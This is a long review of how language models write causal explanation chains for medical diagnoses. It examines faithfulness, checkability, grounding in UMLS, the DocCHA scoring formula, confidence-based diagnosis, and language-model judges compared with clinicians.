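# Causal explanation chains written by language models in medical diagnosis: faithfulness, checking and grounding in UMLS

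## What an explanation chain claims, and what it means to check it

An explanation chain is a series of steps in ordinary language that ends in a diagnosis. Each step links a finding, a bodily mechanism or a disease to the next, often with an arrow. Large language models write such chains when a user asks them to justify a diagnosis.

An explanation chain looks much like the reasoning a doctor might write in a patient's notes, and many researchers treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning by what they assume about the written steps. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made central claims that hold only if the steps reflect the model's internal computation. A chain can also contain factual errors, such as a symptom the patient never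 had or a link between two conditions that have no medical connection.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

In a difficult case, a doctor forms a few hypotheses early, works out what else should be present if each were true, and looks for it. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) draws this account from some thirty years of psychological research. In easy, familiar cases, experts often skip explicit testing and recognise a pattern, either because the patient resembles one they remember or because the case fits a general prototype. *Diagnostic reasoning in cardiovascular medicine* (Brush, Sherbino and Norman, 2022) describes experts as generating candidate diagnoses quickly and intuitively, then testing them.

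Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Charles Sanders Peirce. In his schema, someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect A. The conclusion is only a suspicion because another hypothesis might explain C equally well.

How strong the suspicion should be depends on the probability of the disease before the finding and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the finding occurs with the disease as without it. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after the finding equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If the probability of heart failure is 30% before a test (odds of 3 to 7) and the result has a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds become 15 to 7, a probability of about 68%.

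Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, measures the same progress as a fall in entropy, the uncertainty across all candidate diagnoses, defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits. A finding that raises one of them to 70% and lowers the others to 10% each reduces the entropy by 0.64 bits, to 1.36. Willis also points out that a positive test that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 70% is far more informative than one that raises it from 10% to 13%. An explanation chain would usually show both results with identical arrows.

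According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), clinicians verify a diagnosis before settling on it by asking whether it explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether one diagnosis is enough. The errors Elstein and Schwarz list include forgetting facts that contradict a favoured hypothesis and discounting negative findings. A chain that contains only supporting evidence may hide these errors, even if each step looks sound.

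### What a model does when it reasons in steps

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, each consisting of a question, the intermediate steps and the answer. The model then wrote its own steps before answering new questions. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model achieved the best score then known on a set of school mathematics problems. Today, asking a model to think step by step is often enough, and developers also train models to reason this way without being asked.

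When Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, performance fell to about the level of ordinary prompting. So on those problems, writing the steps first helped the model produce the answer. Wei and colleagues describe the chain as an interpretable window on the model's behaviour, but add that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

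An invented case shows what a medical chain looks like. A 74-year-old woman who had a heart attack four years ago has been breathless on the stairs for three weeks. Both her legs are swollen, and a blood test shows a raised level of natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart releases when its walls stretch. Asked for a diagnosis with reasons, a model writes:

1. Breathlessness on exertion and swelling of both legs → fluid retention
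2. Raised natriuretic peptide → strain on the walls of the heart
3. Earlier heart attack → weakened heart muscle
4. Fluid retention, strained walls and weakened muscle → heart failure

A cardiologist would find little to object to here. That approval settles less than it seems to.

### Three questions behind the word "faithful"

Writers on medical AI use "faithful" for at least three properties. A chain is faithful to the record if every finding it cites is in the patient's data and it omits no decisive finding. It agrees with medical knowledge if its links are generally true in medicine. It is faithful to the decision if its stated reasons are the ones that determined the model's answer. A chain can have any two of these properties and lack the third, as small changes to a case show.

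Suppose the notes record that the woman does not wake breathless at night, but the model misreads them and cites night-time breathlessness as a further reason to diagnose heart failure. The link between that symptom and heart failure is medically sound, but the chain is false of this patient because she doesn't have the symptom. If the misreading tipped the model towards heart failure, the chain is also an accurate account of the model's decision.

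Now suppose the model cites only findings in the notes, but writes that the raised peptide causes the swelling by making the kidneys hold on to salt and water. In fact, the peptide makes the kidneys excrete salt. If the model relied on the mistaken rule, the chain is faithful to the record and to the decision but wrong about physiology, though the diagnosis may still be right.

The last variant keeps the four steps unchanged and adds the heading "Heart failure clinic" to the notes. Suppose the model gives the same answer when someone deletes the swelling, the peptide and the heart attack, but changes it when someone deletes the heading. Every step is true of the patient and medically sound, but none of them determined the answer.

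*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) addresses this last failure by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning.

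They conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Many evaluations ignore this. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reference answer fails too, because it measures how the model ought to have reasoned rather than how it did. On this view, a panel of cardiologists could establish that the four-step chain is medically sound without learning whether the model relied on the clinic heading.

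Medical papers don't consistently use "faithfulness" in this sense. In *DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), physicians annotated 511 hospital notes with the observations that support each diagnosis and a rationale for each observation. Its "faithfulness" score counts how often a model's rationale and intermediate diagnosis match the physicians' for the same observation, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness from plausibility, but its faithfulness covers adherence to the task as well as to the model's reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and reports that deleting a stated reason from the question seldom changed the answer. A high "faithfulness" score in one of these papers therefore doesn't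 imply a high score in another.

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a chain to be faithful to the decision. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering one can alter the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on an undisclosed motive. The chain must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and it must be sound by the standards of correct reasoning. Soundness fits better under medical knowledge, because a model can reason incorrectly, as the paper acknowledges, and a chain that accurately reports the mistaken kidney rule is unsound but still shows a doctor precisely what went wrong.

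Researchers also disagree about whether a faithful chain must be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any explanation in words compresses the process behind it, so a missing factor may show only that a chain is incomplete, not that it is false. If both the clinic heading and the peptide pushed the model towards a diagnosis of heart failure, a chain that mentions only the peptide is true but incomplete. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a deception, but it is weaker when the omitted factor almost entirely determined the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

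### Which way an arrow points

In an explanation chain, an arrow between heart failure and leg swelling may mean that heart failure causes the swelling or that the swelling is evidence of heart failure. Both statements are correct. Pearl (1987) distinguished rules of everyday reasoning that evoke an expectation, such as expecting smoke from fire, from those that evoke an explanation, such as suspecting fire from smoke. Poole and Mackworth (2010) call reasoning from causes to effects causal and reasoning from effects to possible causes evidential.

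The four-step chain mixes them. The first two links go from effect to cause, since fluid retention produces the swelling and strain on the heart walls releases the peptide. The third goes from cause to effect, since a heart attack damages muscle. The fourth does both, since weakened muscle is a cause of heart failure and fluid retention is one of its effects.

Joining a link that runs from cause to effect with one that runs from effect to cause can produce a false conclusion. Standing all day causes swollen legs, and swollen legs suggest heart failure. Both premises are acceptable, but it doesn't follow that standing all day suggests heart failure. Learning that a patient stood all day weakens the case for heart failure, because it gives the swelling a harmless explanation. Direction also matters for treatment, because compression stockings may reduce swelling caused by heart failure but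 will not repair the heart.

Many systems call their arrows causal regardless. *DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that questions patients and then draws a "causal graph" from symptoms and history to a diagnosis. The paper defines an arrow from a to b as meaning that a contributes to or precedes b. But in its worked example, arrows lead from a toddler's repeated fever to a viral infection. The infection caused the fever and came before it, so the arrows make sense only if they mean that the fever is evidence of the infection.

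Wang and colleagues label their arrows more carefully. An arrow from a medical premise to a diagnosis is a "supporting" edge, and a different kind of arrow links a broad diagnosis to a more specific one. *MedEinst* (2026) describes a system that also works in the causal direction, from disease to evidence. It looks up the evidence each candidate disease should produce and penalises the candidate if that evidence remains unverified. This resembles the way doctors search for predicted findings, as described by Elstein and Schwarz, and it can reveal missing evidence that would not appear in a chain of supporting findings.

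### What makes a step checkable

Checkability is the extent to which a person or a program can confirm or refute each step separately with reasonable effort. Liu and colleagues describe it as a main advantage of drawing the explanation as a graph, since a reader can then inspect or revise each link independently. How much this helps depends on what the links contain.

The peptide result is easy to check because the record contains one laboratory value, with a date and a reference range. "Fluid retention" is harder because it is an inference that may not appear anywhere in the notes, so a checker would have to look for weight gain or signs on examination. The fourth link combines three claims, so a verdict of "wrong" would not show which of them failed. A claim of absence is the hardest to check, because confirming that nothing else explains the swelling requires reading the whole record,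 including the list of medicines. If the woman takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that often causes swollen ankles, every link in the chain can pass its check even though the chain omits a possible cause that the doctor needed to know about.

Checking whether a step decided the answer requires a different method, such as restarting the model many times from points before and after the step and counting how often it reaches its original answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a geometry problem in which a model twice stops to look for a mistake, in nearly the same words. The first self-check did not change the probability of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps by reading the text did better than a simple baseline, but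 fell well short of what the measurements would have allowed. These were mathematics problems, and medical chains are usually shorter, but there is no obvious reason why the influence of a sentence about leg swelling should be easier to judge from the text.

A checker therefore has to experiment on the model by changing the question or the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these perturbation tests are also proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Each test has its own assumptions, and different tests can give conflicting results for the same model.

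Checking a chain against medical knowledge requires a reference work that a program can search. One kind is an ontology, a curated list of concepts with coded relations between them, such as the large clinical terminology SNOMED CT. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, links SNOMED CT to many other vocabularies through shared concept codes. Developers often use such sources to build knowledge graphs, which store medical facts as concepts joined by named relations. Grounding means supplying a model with this material or checking its output against it. For example, a program might look up whether any source relates heart failure to leg swelling, and in which direction. UMLS alone can't establish whether this patient's peptide level is high enough to matter, because it lacks diagnostic thresholds. Wang and colleagues built their own graph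 from clinical guidelines partly for that reason.

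## Turning an explanation into a graph and scoring it

DocCHA, the patient-questioning program that Liu and colleagues described in 2025, gives a whole explanation chain a single score. It looks up the links in medical databases, adds a measure of coherence and a measure of entailment, and asks the patient another question if the total is too low. The formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to see which errors they would catch.

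### From a conversation to a graph

DocCHA begins by collecting symptoms. A language model extracts those the patient has mentioned and proposes several candidate diagnoses. The program then estimates how well each symptom separates the candidates, using the variance of the symptom's probability across them. Suppose the candidates for the breathless 74-year-old are heart failure and asthma. If 90% of patients with either disease are breathless, the variance is zero, and more detail about her breathing will barely help to separate the two. If swollen legs occur in 70% of patients with heart failure and 10% of those with asthma, the variance is 0.09, so DocCHA gives priority to asking about her legs.

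To decide whether it has enough information about the patient's symptoms, DocCHA averages two fractions. The first is the fraction of typical symptoms she has reported for the best-matching candidate diagnosis. The second is the fraction of details, such as onset and severity, that she has given. If the average is below a threshold, DocCHA asks up to four follow-up questions. It then does much the same for her medical history, using a score that gives a weight of 0.4 to coverage of the relevant categories, such as medicines and long-term illnesses, 0.3 to relevance and 0.3 to how certain her answers sound.

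The model writes the explanation chain only at this point. The prompt tells it to extract the facts, infer the most likely diagnosis, and construct a graph in which "A → B" means that A leads to B. The diagnosis therefore comes before the chain that should support it. DocCHA's chain may still be medically sound, but this order gives little reason to think that the chain led the model to the diagnosis, as with the answer-first chains that Wei and colleagues tested.

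The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that its links are arrows and no path along them leads back to its starting point. This rules out circular arguments, such as explaining fluid retention by heart failure and heart failure by fluid retention. It also keeps the graph from showing real feedback loops. Heart failure makes the kidneys retain fluid, and the extra fluid puts more strain on the heart, but an acyclic graph can show only one of these effects.

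Models make mistakes when they draw such graphs. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on general-knowledge questions that take two to four steps to answer. The stronger models connected the steps almost perfectly when they were given the steps and their answers. When the models had to write the whole graph, they recovered between 34% and 89% of the correct dependencies. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78% on two-step questions and 34% on four-step ones.

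Converting an explanation that already exists seems to be easier. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, had GPT-5.4 turn 750 diagnostic explanations from five models into graphs. Patel, a physician, then checked 30 of the graphs against the text and found that 98.4% of their 1,783 arrows matched it. An arrow can match the text and still be medically wrong. The graph also depends on which model extracts it. Graphs that two different models extracted from the same text scored 0.59 on Patel's similarity measure, compared with 0.83 when GPT-5.4 processed the same text twice. Any score that counts links will include some of that variation.

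### One number for the whole chain

DocCHA's score has three components. Coherence, C_coh, comes from a language model that rates how well the statements follow one another. Medical plausibility, C_med, is the share of links that appear in UMLS or in SemMedDB, a database of relations that software extracted from biomedical abstracts:

C_med = |E ∩ E_UMLS| / |E|

Here E is the set of links in the chain, and E_UMLS is the set of links in the databases. If a chain has five links and the program finds two of them, C_med is 0.4. The last component, C_entail, comes from a classifier that estimates an entailment probability for each link. The total is a weighted average:

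C_causal = 0.4 C_coh + 0.3 C_med + 0.3 C_entail

A chain with a serious error can still have a high average score. Suppose a chain has five links. Four appear in the databases and have entailment probabilities of 0.95, while the fifth is false, appears in none of the databases and has a probability of 0.05. C_med is then 0.8. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they combine the probabilities of separate links, but if they average them, C_entail is 0.77. With a coherence of 0.9, the chain scores 0.83.

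DocCHA looks for a weak link only when the total falls below a threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give, so this chain might pass without a question about the false link. Checking the lowest-scoring link, whatever the total, would catch the problem.

### A feverish toddler, link by link

The paper's example is a conversation about a 27-month-old boy who has had repeated fevers of up to 38.5°C for about two days. His hands, feet and buttocks felt cold before he took any medicine. The parent reports no chills, sweating or shivering, and no runny nose, cough or diarrhoea. He is taking paracetamol and cefixime, an antibiotic. In DocCHA's graph, plus signs join several findings, and an arrow leads from them to "viral (not bacterial) infection". Another arrow leads from there to the diagnosis, "viral upper respiratory infection".

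The graph starts with the repeated fever. *Fever in Children* (Barbi, Marzuillo and colleagues, 2017) notes that most feverish children have a mild viral illness, so a virus is a good guess, but bacterial infections cause fever too. The guess is based on how common viral infections are, and the graph doesn't include that information.

The cold hands and feet do not point to a virus either. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, lists cool extremities among the signs to check for dehydration in a feverish child. Some guidelines covered in *A systematic review of clinical guidelines on the management of acute, community-acquired CNS infections* list cold hands and feet as a symptom of bacterial meningitis in children. Cold hands and feet are also common while a temperature is rising, so the fever alone may explain them in this boy.

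The absence of chills is better evidence, because it makes a bacterial cause somewhat less likely. Barbi and colleagues cite a serious bacterial infection rate of 15% in feverish children with rigors (bouts of violent shivering) and 6% in those without.

The absence of a cough, however, is evidence against the final diagnosis of an upper respiratory infection. So is the absence of a runny nose, which the parent reported in the same answer but the graph leaves out. No respiratory symptom remains to support the diagnosis. Patel's graphs have a separate type of arrow for evidence against a diagnosis. DocCHA has no such arrow, so "no cough" appears among the evidence for a respiratory illness.

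The graph also includes "no blood test", although nobody mentions a blood test in the conversation as printed. NICE advises specialists not to test routinely when a feverish child has no signs of serious illness, so going without a test may be good practice, but it isn't evidence of the cause. Cefixime treats bacteria and has no effect on viruses, so a fever that persisted despite it might suggest a virus. If that was the reasoning, it is missing from the graph, and a partly treated bacterial infection would still be possible.

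The last arrow, from viral infection to viral upper respiratory infection, goes from a broad category to a narrower one with no reason given. If a doctor examined this boy and found no cause, the usual term would be "fever without source". Barbi and colleagues warn that such children may have a urinary infection with no obvious signs. Urinary infection is the most common serious bacterial infection in feverish children under two, with a prevalence of about 7%. The boy is slightly older than that, but it would still have been sensible to ask about his urine, and nobody does so in the printed conversation.

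The diagnosis may still be right. The example comes with no scores, and its C_med would depend on how a programmer counted the links. Suppose the databases link only fever with viral infection, and viral infection with the final diagnosis. If each of the seven findings has its own arrow, the graph has eight links, two of which are in the databases, so C_med is 0.25. If the seven findings share one link, and the program accepts it because the fever matches, C_med is 1.

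### What the weights reward

Two invented explanations of the 74-year-old's swollen legs show how gaps in the databases affect the score. In chain A, she stopped taking her water tablets a month ago because they kept her up at night, fluid built up, and her weakened heart could not cope. Suppose chain A is true, but only one of its five links is in the databases. In chain B, damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine, the protein level in the blood falls, and fluid seeps into the tissues. Every link in chain B is textbook medicine and appears in the databases, but nothing in her record suggests that she is losing protein.

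| | Coherence | C_med | Entailment | Score with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A: sound, poorly covered | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Chain B: textbook, wrong for this patient | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The wrong explanation scores higher than chain A under DocCHA's weights. Doubling the weight on C_med widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.42. For chain A to score higher with the weight on coherence kept at 0.4, a developer would have to cut the weight on C_med below about 0.16 and move the remaining weight to entailment.

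These figures also assume that the entailment classifier detects how badly chain B fits the patient. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether it compares each link with what the patient said or only compares the link's two ends with each other. If it doesn't use the patient's statements, chain B could score well on entailment too.

Coherence has the largest weight but doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds 0.36 to both chains. Patel found a more extreme case in the similarity score for diagnostic graphs. Clinical findings and diagnoses together carried 45% of the weight but supplied about 0.3% of the total, because the graphs had almost none of them in common. Measures of a graph's form, also weighted 45% in total, supplied about 89%. If current models write almost uniformly fluent chains, DocCHA's coherence component may also do little to separate good explanations from bad ones.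 Liu and colleagues do not report the component scores needed to check this.

### Asking about the weakest link

When the total is too low, DocCHA picks the weakest link, typically one with low entailment or missing from the databases, and asks the patient about it. The question might be about the order of events or possible exposure to an infection. The prompt for this step also includes an instruction to reread the graph and identify links that seem speculative, non-medical or vague. The link the model chooses this way may not be the one with the lowest score, and Liu and colleagues do not explain which takes priority.

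Some evidence suggests that low confidence can locate an error. Liu, Fu and Wu had Llama-3.1-70B answer each step of a question many times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. When the final answer was wrong, the least confident step was the first wrong one 70% of the time. The chains were short, so even a random pick would often have been right, and the model worked from correct graphs. DocCHA identifies weak links using different signals, which nobody has tested in this way.

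A patient can help with only some weak links. She can say whether the swelling began before the breathlessness, which may confirm or refute a claim about her, but not whether natriuretic peptide rises when the heart walls stretch. If that link is missing from UMLS, her answer will not add it, and C_med will stay the same unless the model rewrites the chain. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) describes a system that returns to the medical source instead. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the system rejects a direct link from stagnant blood to a blocked artery in the brain because the knowledge graph supports that link only weakly, and then revises the reasoning. The direct link leaves out the clot that the stagnant blood must first form.

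The weakest link may also be the wrong thing to ask about. If amlodipine is causing the 74-year-old's swelling, the useful question is about a medicine that isn't in the chain. DocCHA relies on its earlier history questions to find that medicine. Other systems choose questions by comparing diagnoses. *MedKGI* (2025) selects the question with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty across the candidate diagnoses. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) uses a knowledge graph to ask about findings that would confirm or rule out a candidate disease.

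### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested DocCHA on real Chinese consultations translated into English. They used 100 from IMCS21, a set of online pediatric consultations covering ten common diagnoses, and 120 from DX. A language model played the patient. It answered a question if the original transcript contained the answer, and otherwise replied, "I didn't notice that." This keeps the simulated patient from inventing symptoms, but a good question gets no useful answer if the original doctor never obtained one.

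| System | Accuracy, IMCS21 | Accuracy, DX | Information recall, IMCS21 | Turns, IMCS21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 90.68% | 89.96% | 52.12% | 6.8 |
| DocCHA with GPT-4o | 95.86% | 94.14% | 54.49% | 7.1 |
| DocCHA without the graph module | 94.29% | 92.67% | 54.06% | 6.6 |

On IMCS21, DocCHA's advantage over GPT-4o is about five consultations. Even if it got those five right and missed none that GPT-4o got right, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in sixteen. A gain of similar size on DX makes chance a less likely explanation. A single run on 100 consultations can only give whole-number percentages, so the reported 95.86% must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of cases, and the paper doesn't explain which.

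The evidence for the graph module is weaker. Removing it lowers performance by 1.57 percentage points on IMCS21 and 1.47 on DX, or about three consultations out of 220. Removing the symptom module has a larger effect, 2.3 points on IMCS21. DocCHA also asks about half a question fewer without the graph module, so the extra information from asking more might account for the whole difference, even if the graph didn't help to choose the question. Replacing the weakest-link question with an ordinary follow-up would show whether the graph helped, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

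Liu and colleagues also claim "over 30% improvement in symptom recall" in the abstract, and they kept the claim in the version they published at a conference in August 2025. Information recall is the share of medically relevant facts in the transcript that the system's questions bring out. On IMCS21 it rises from 52.12% to 54.49%, a gain of 2.37 points, or about 4.5% in relative terms. Compared with LLaMA-3, the weakest baseline, the relative gain is about 14% on IMCS21 and 15% on DX. No pair of recall figures in the results shows a gain near 30%. DocCHA still misses almost half of the relevant facts, so a chain that accurately reports everything DocCHA has learned could leave out something decisive.

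### Does ontology grounding "degrade quality"?

Liu and colleagues also varied the weights in the score. They conclude that over-reliance on ontology grounding "degrades quality", and that giving coherence the highest weight produces the most accurate and interpretable reasoning. But they measured diagnostic accuracy, the similarity between the predicted and correct diagnosis labels, information recall and the number of turns. Nobody rated the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether more grounding made them better or worse.

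As described, DocCHA's weights can affect the diagnosis only by changing when it asks another question. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. With the default weights, both chains about the swollen legs score below it, so DocCHA asks another question. With a weight of 0.6 on C_med, chain B's score rises to 0.86, and DocCHA accepts an explanation that doesn't fit the patient. If the threshold is 0.7, DocCHA asks another question about chain A and accepts chain B with either set of weights. So too much weight on the databases could plausibly lower accuracy, but how much depends on the threshold, which the paper doesn't report.

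Liu and colleagues say they based the default weights on clinical principles, and these weights also performed best for all three modules. They compared the weights on the same two data sets as the main experiment and do not describe confirming the result on separate consultations.

Diagnostic accuracy is a poor substitute for rating the explanation. The toddler's diagnosis would count as correct if it matched the label, even though the graph cites a missing cough as evidence for it. Patel found that the graphs of two models were about as similar when both had the right diagnosis (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). The similarity measure mostly reflects the form of the graphs, so this result is weak evidence about clinical reasoning, but it doesn't support using accuracy as a proxy.

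### Confidence in diseases instead of links

An earlier design scores the candidate diseases. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis*, trained a model called DiagnosisGPT to work in five steps. It summarises the symptoms, retrieves a few candidate diseases, discusses how well each one fits, and gives each a confidence, with the confidences adding up to 1. In the last step, it diagnoses the leading disease if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise asks about another symptom. In one example, the leading disease had a confidence of only 0.45, so the model asked a question, and the answer raised the probability of the correct disease enough for a diagnosis.

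Chen and colleagues trained the model to choose the symptom that would most reduce the entropy of these confidences, the measure of uncertainty that Willis uses. As written, their formula covers only the case where the patient has the symptom. A full calculation would also include the case where the patient does not, and weight the two cases by their probabilities.

Unlike DocCHA's graph, the list of confidences shows a doctor the alternative diagnoses. If the toddler's results had been 0.5 for a viral respiratory infection and 0.3 for a urinary infection, the need for a urine test would be obvious. But a confidence of 0.5 doesn't show which step of the reasoning is weak, which DocCHA is meant to find.

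The confidences are also numbers that DiagnosisGPT learned to write. For its training data, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 generate reasoning and confidences for synthetic patients whose disease they already knew. When GPT-4 gave a wrong disease too much confidence, they prompted it to rethink until the numbers were acceptable. DiagnosisGPT therefore learned from reasoning that GPT-4 had sometimes revised to suit a known answer. In the experiments of Liu, Fu and Wu, agreement among an untrained model's repeated answers was a better guide to whether its answer was right than the confidence it stated. DiagnosisGPT's training may have made its confidences more reliable. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the symptoms and let it abstain at confidences below 0.55, more than 90% of the diagnoses it made were correct.

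The threshold also gives the user some control. On 1,148 real cases, each with three candidate diseases to choose from, DiagnosisGPT was right 56.9% of the time without asking questions. With a threshold of 0.6, it asked 3.1 questions on average and was right 64.5% of the time. GPT-4 asked 0.6 questions on average and was right 62.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 2,000 explanations and people judge 100. They found the chains covered the symptoms and candidate diseases more completely than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but they did not check whether each statement was true.

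DiagnosisGPT's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 44.2% when it had to find the candidates itself among 9,604 diseases. DocCHA's 95.86% accuracy comes from consultations with ten possible diagnoses, and it might also fall in a clinic, where many more are possible.

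## Coherence scores and language-model judges

Coherence has the largest weight in DocCHA's score. Researchers usually measure it by calculating how predictable the text is to a language model or by asking a language model to rate the text against a written scale.

### Scoring text by its probability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. BARTScore, which Weizhe Yuan, Graham Neubig and Pengfei Liu introduced in 2021, uses these probabilities to evaluate a finished text. With equal weights, the score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

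score = (1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the tokens, and x is a text that the model reads first, such as the patient's notes. Scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means the text was more predictable. Dividing by m keeps long chains from scoring worse because they have more tokens.

A predictable chain can be false. Compare two invented explanations of swollen legs:

- **Fluent and false:** Natriuretic peptide makes the kidneys retain salt and water, so the legs swell.
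- **Clumsy and true:** Heart weak, pump less; kidneys, they keep salt, water; legs then big.

The fluent chain states the opposite of what the peptide does. Suppose the error makes "retain" improbable, at 0.05, while each of the other twelve words has a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, and counting each word as one token, the chain scores −0.87. If the awkward phrasing gives every word of the clumsy chain a probability of 0.15, that chain scores −1.90. The false chain scores higher because its error affects only one word in thirteen and lowers the score by only 0.18. A missing "no" can also reverse a finding while lowering the score just as little.

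Using the patient's notes as x only partly helps. Words that appear in the notes become more predictable, so a chain tends to score higher when it repeats findings from the notes, whether or not those findings support the diagnosis.

### Rating coherence with a rubric

A language-model judge scores a text against a rubric, which describes what each score means. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used judges to evaluate models that question patients, order tests and make diagnoses in a simulated hospital. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote second opinions on 190 difficult published cases. Each model played a panel of specialists and combined their opinions into a final report.

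| Level | AI Consilium, 0 to 3 | CP-Env, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3: a clear chain from the data through mechanisms and alternative diagnoses to the conclusion and treatment, with attention to timing | 10: a complete chain from questions to tests, diagnosis and treatment, with consistent causal logic |
| Middle | 2: generally coherent, with limited gaps in logic, mechanism or timing<br>1: fragments of logic, with important conclusions unexplained | 5: partly coherent, with one link missing or a minor mismatch |
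| Bottom | 0: conclusions that do not follow from the data, contradict them or rest on invented facts | 0: a major break in the logic or an inconsistency |

These rubrics measure more than whether the steps follow from one another. In AI Consilium, reasoning that relies on an invented fact can score at most 1 for coherence, so the score also partly measures faithfulness to the record. Structured reports by one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, averaged 1.58 for factual accuracy but 2.50 for coherence. This may mean that the model's factual errors rarely affected its reasoning, or that the judge applied the limit inconsistently.

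CP-Env's coherence score seems to depend on how much reasoning a model displays. Seed-OSS had the highest score, 64.7 out of 100, but its five suggested diagnoses included the correct one in only 17.9% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine models. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 47.4%, and a coherence score of 20.7. Zhu and colleagues attribute Seed-OSS's high score to its extended thinking, and they warn that GPT-5's may be too low because its reasoning is hidden. Across the nine models, the correlation between coherence and diagnostic accuracy is about −0.66. With so few models, this could be a coincidence, but it doesn't support using coherence as a sign of accuracy.

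In AI Consilium, the judge gave 90.4% of the 3,040 final reports the top score for coherence. Among the conclusions it rated, 62.8% received a 0 or 1 on a criterion that includes agreement with the published diagnosis. At least 47% of all reports therefore had both the top coherence score and a 0 or 1 for the conclusion. These scores aren't necessarily contradictory, because careful reasoning from incomplete evidence can lead to a wrong diagnosis. But a doctor who saw only the coherence score would learn little about whether to trust the conclusion.

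*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model explains the prediction as a narrative, and a different model rates the narrative's coherence from 0 to 1, using a single score for internal consistency, logical order and freedom from contradictions. The average score was 0.80.

The same judge rates faithfulness, plausibility, usefulness and "sensemaking", and the average of these four ratings is called the "human-aligned" score. Despite the name, no clinician gave any of the ratings, and a study with clinicians is still to come. The narratives scored 0.807, compared with 0.558 for a text version of SHAP, a standard method that credits each input with a share of the prediction. The largest gap was in sensemaking, at 0.793 and 0.270, while faithfulness hardly differed, at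 0.761 and 0.753. The 30 runs behind these averages reused the same patient data, so they measure how much the scores vary between runs, not between patients.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

Six physicians rated reports for AI Consilium, and Bokov and colleagues tuned the instructions of a language-model judge to bring its scores closer to the physicians' scores. On cases not used for tuning, the judge's average error for factual accuracy fell from 1.22 points to 0.63. Its average error for coherence stayed at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 3. If the physicians had used all four levels equally often, a judge that always answered 2 would have had an average error of 1.0.

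Bokov and colleagues set aside 30 cases for this check, but the fractions in their results suggest that the coherence figure comes from only nine ratings of three cases. That is too few to establish how good the judge is.

Bokov and colleagues also summarise larger comparisons. In a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, more than 400 physicians rated model answers to real cases quite differently from how matched AI evaluators rated them. A 2026 study by Williams and colleagues compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining several judges helped little. Croxford and colleagues found high agreement in 2025, but their study tested judges on summaries of clinical records, and judging a summary is a narrower task than judging a diagnosis.

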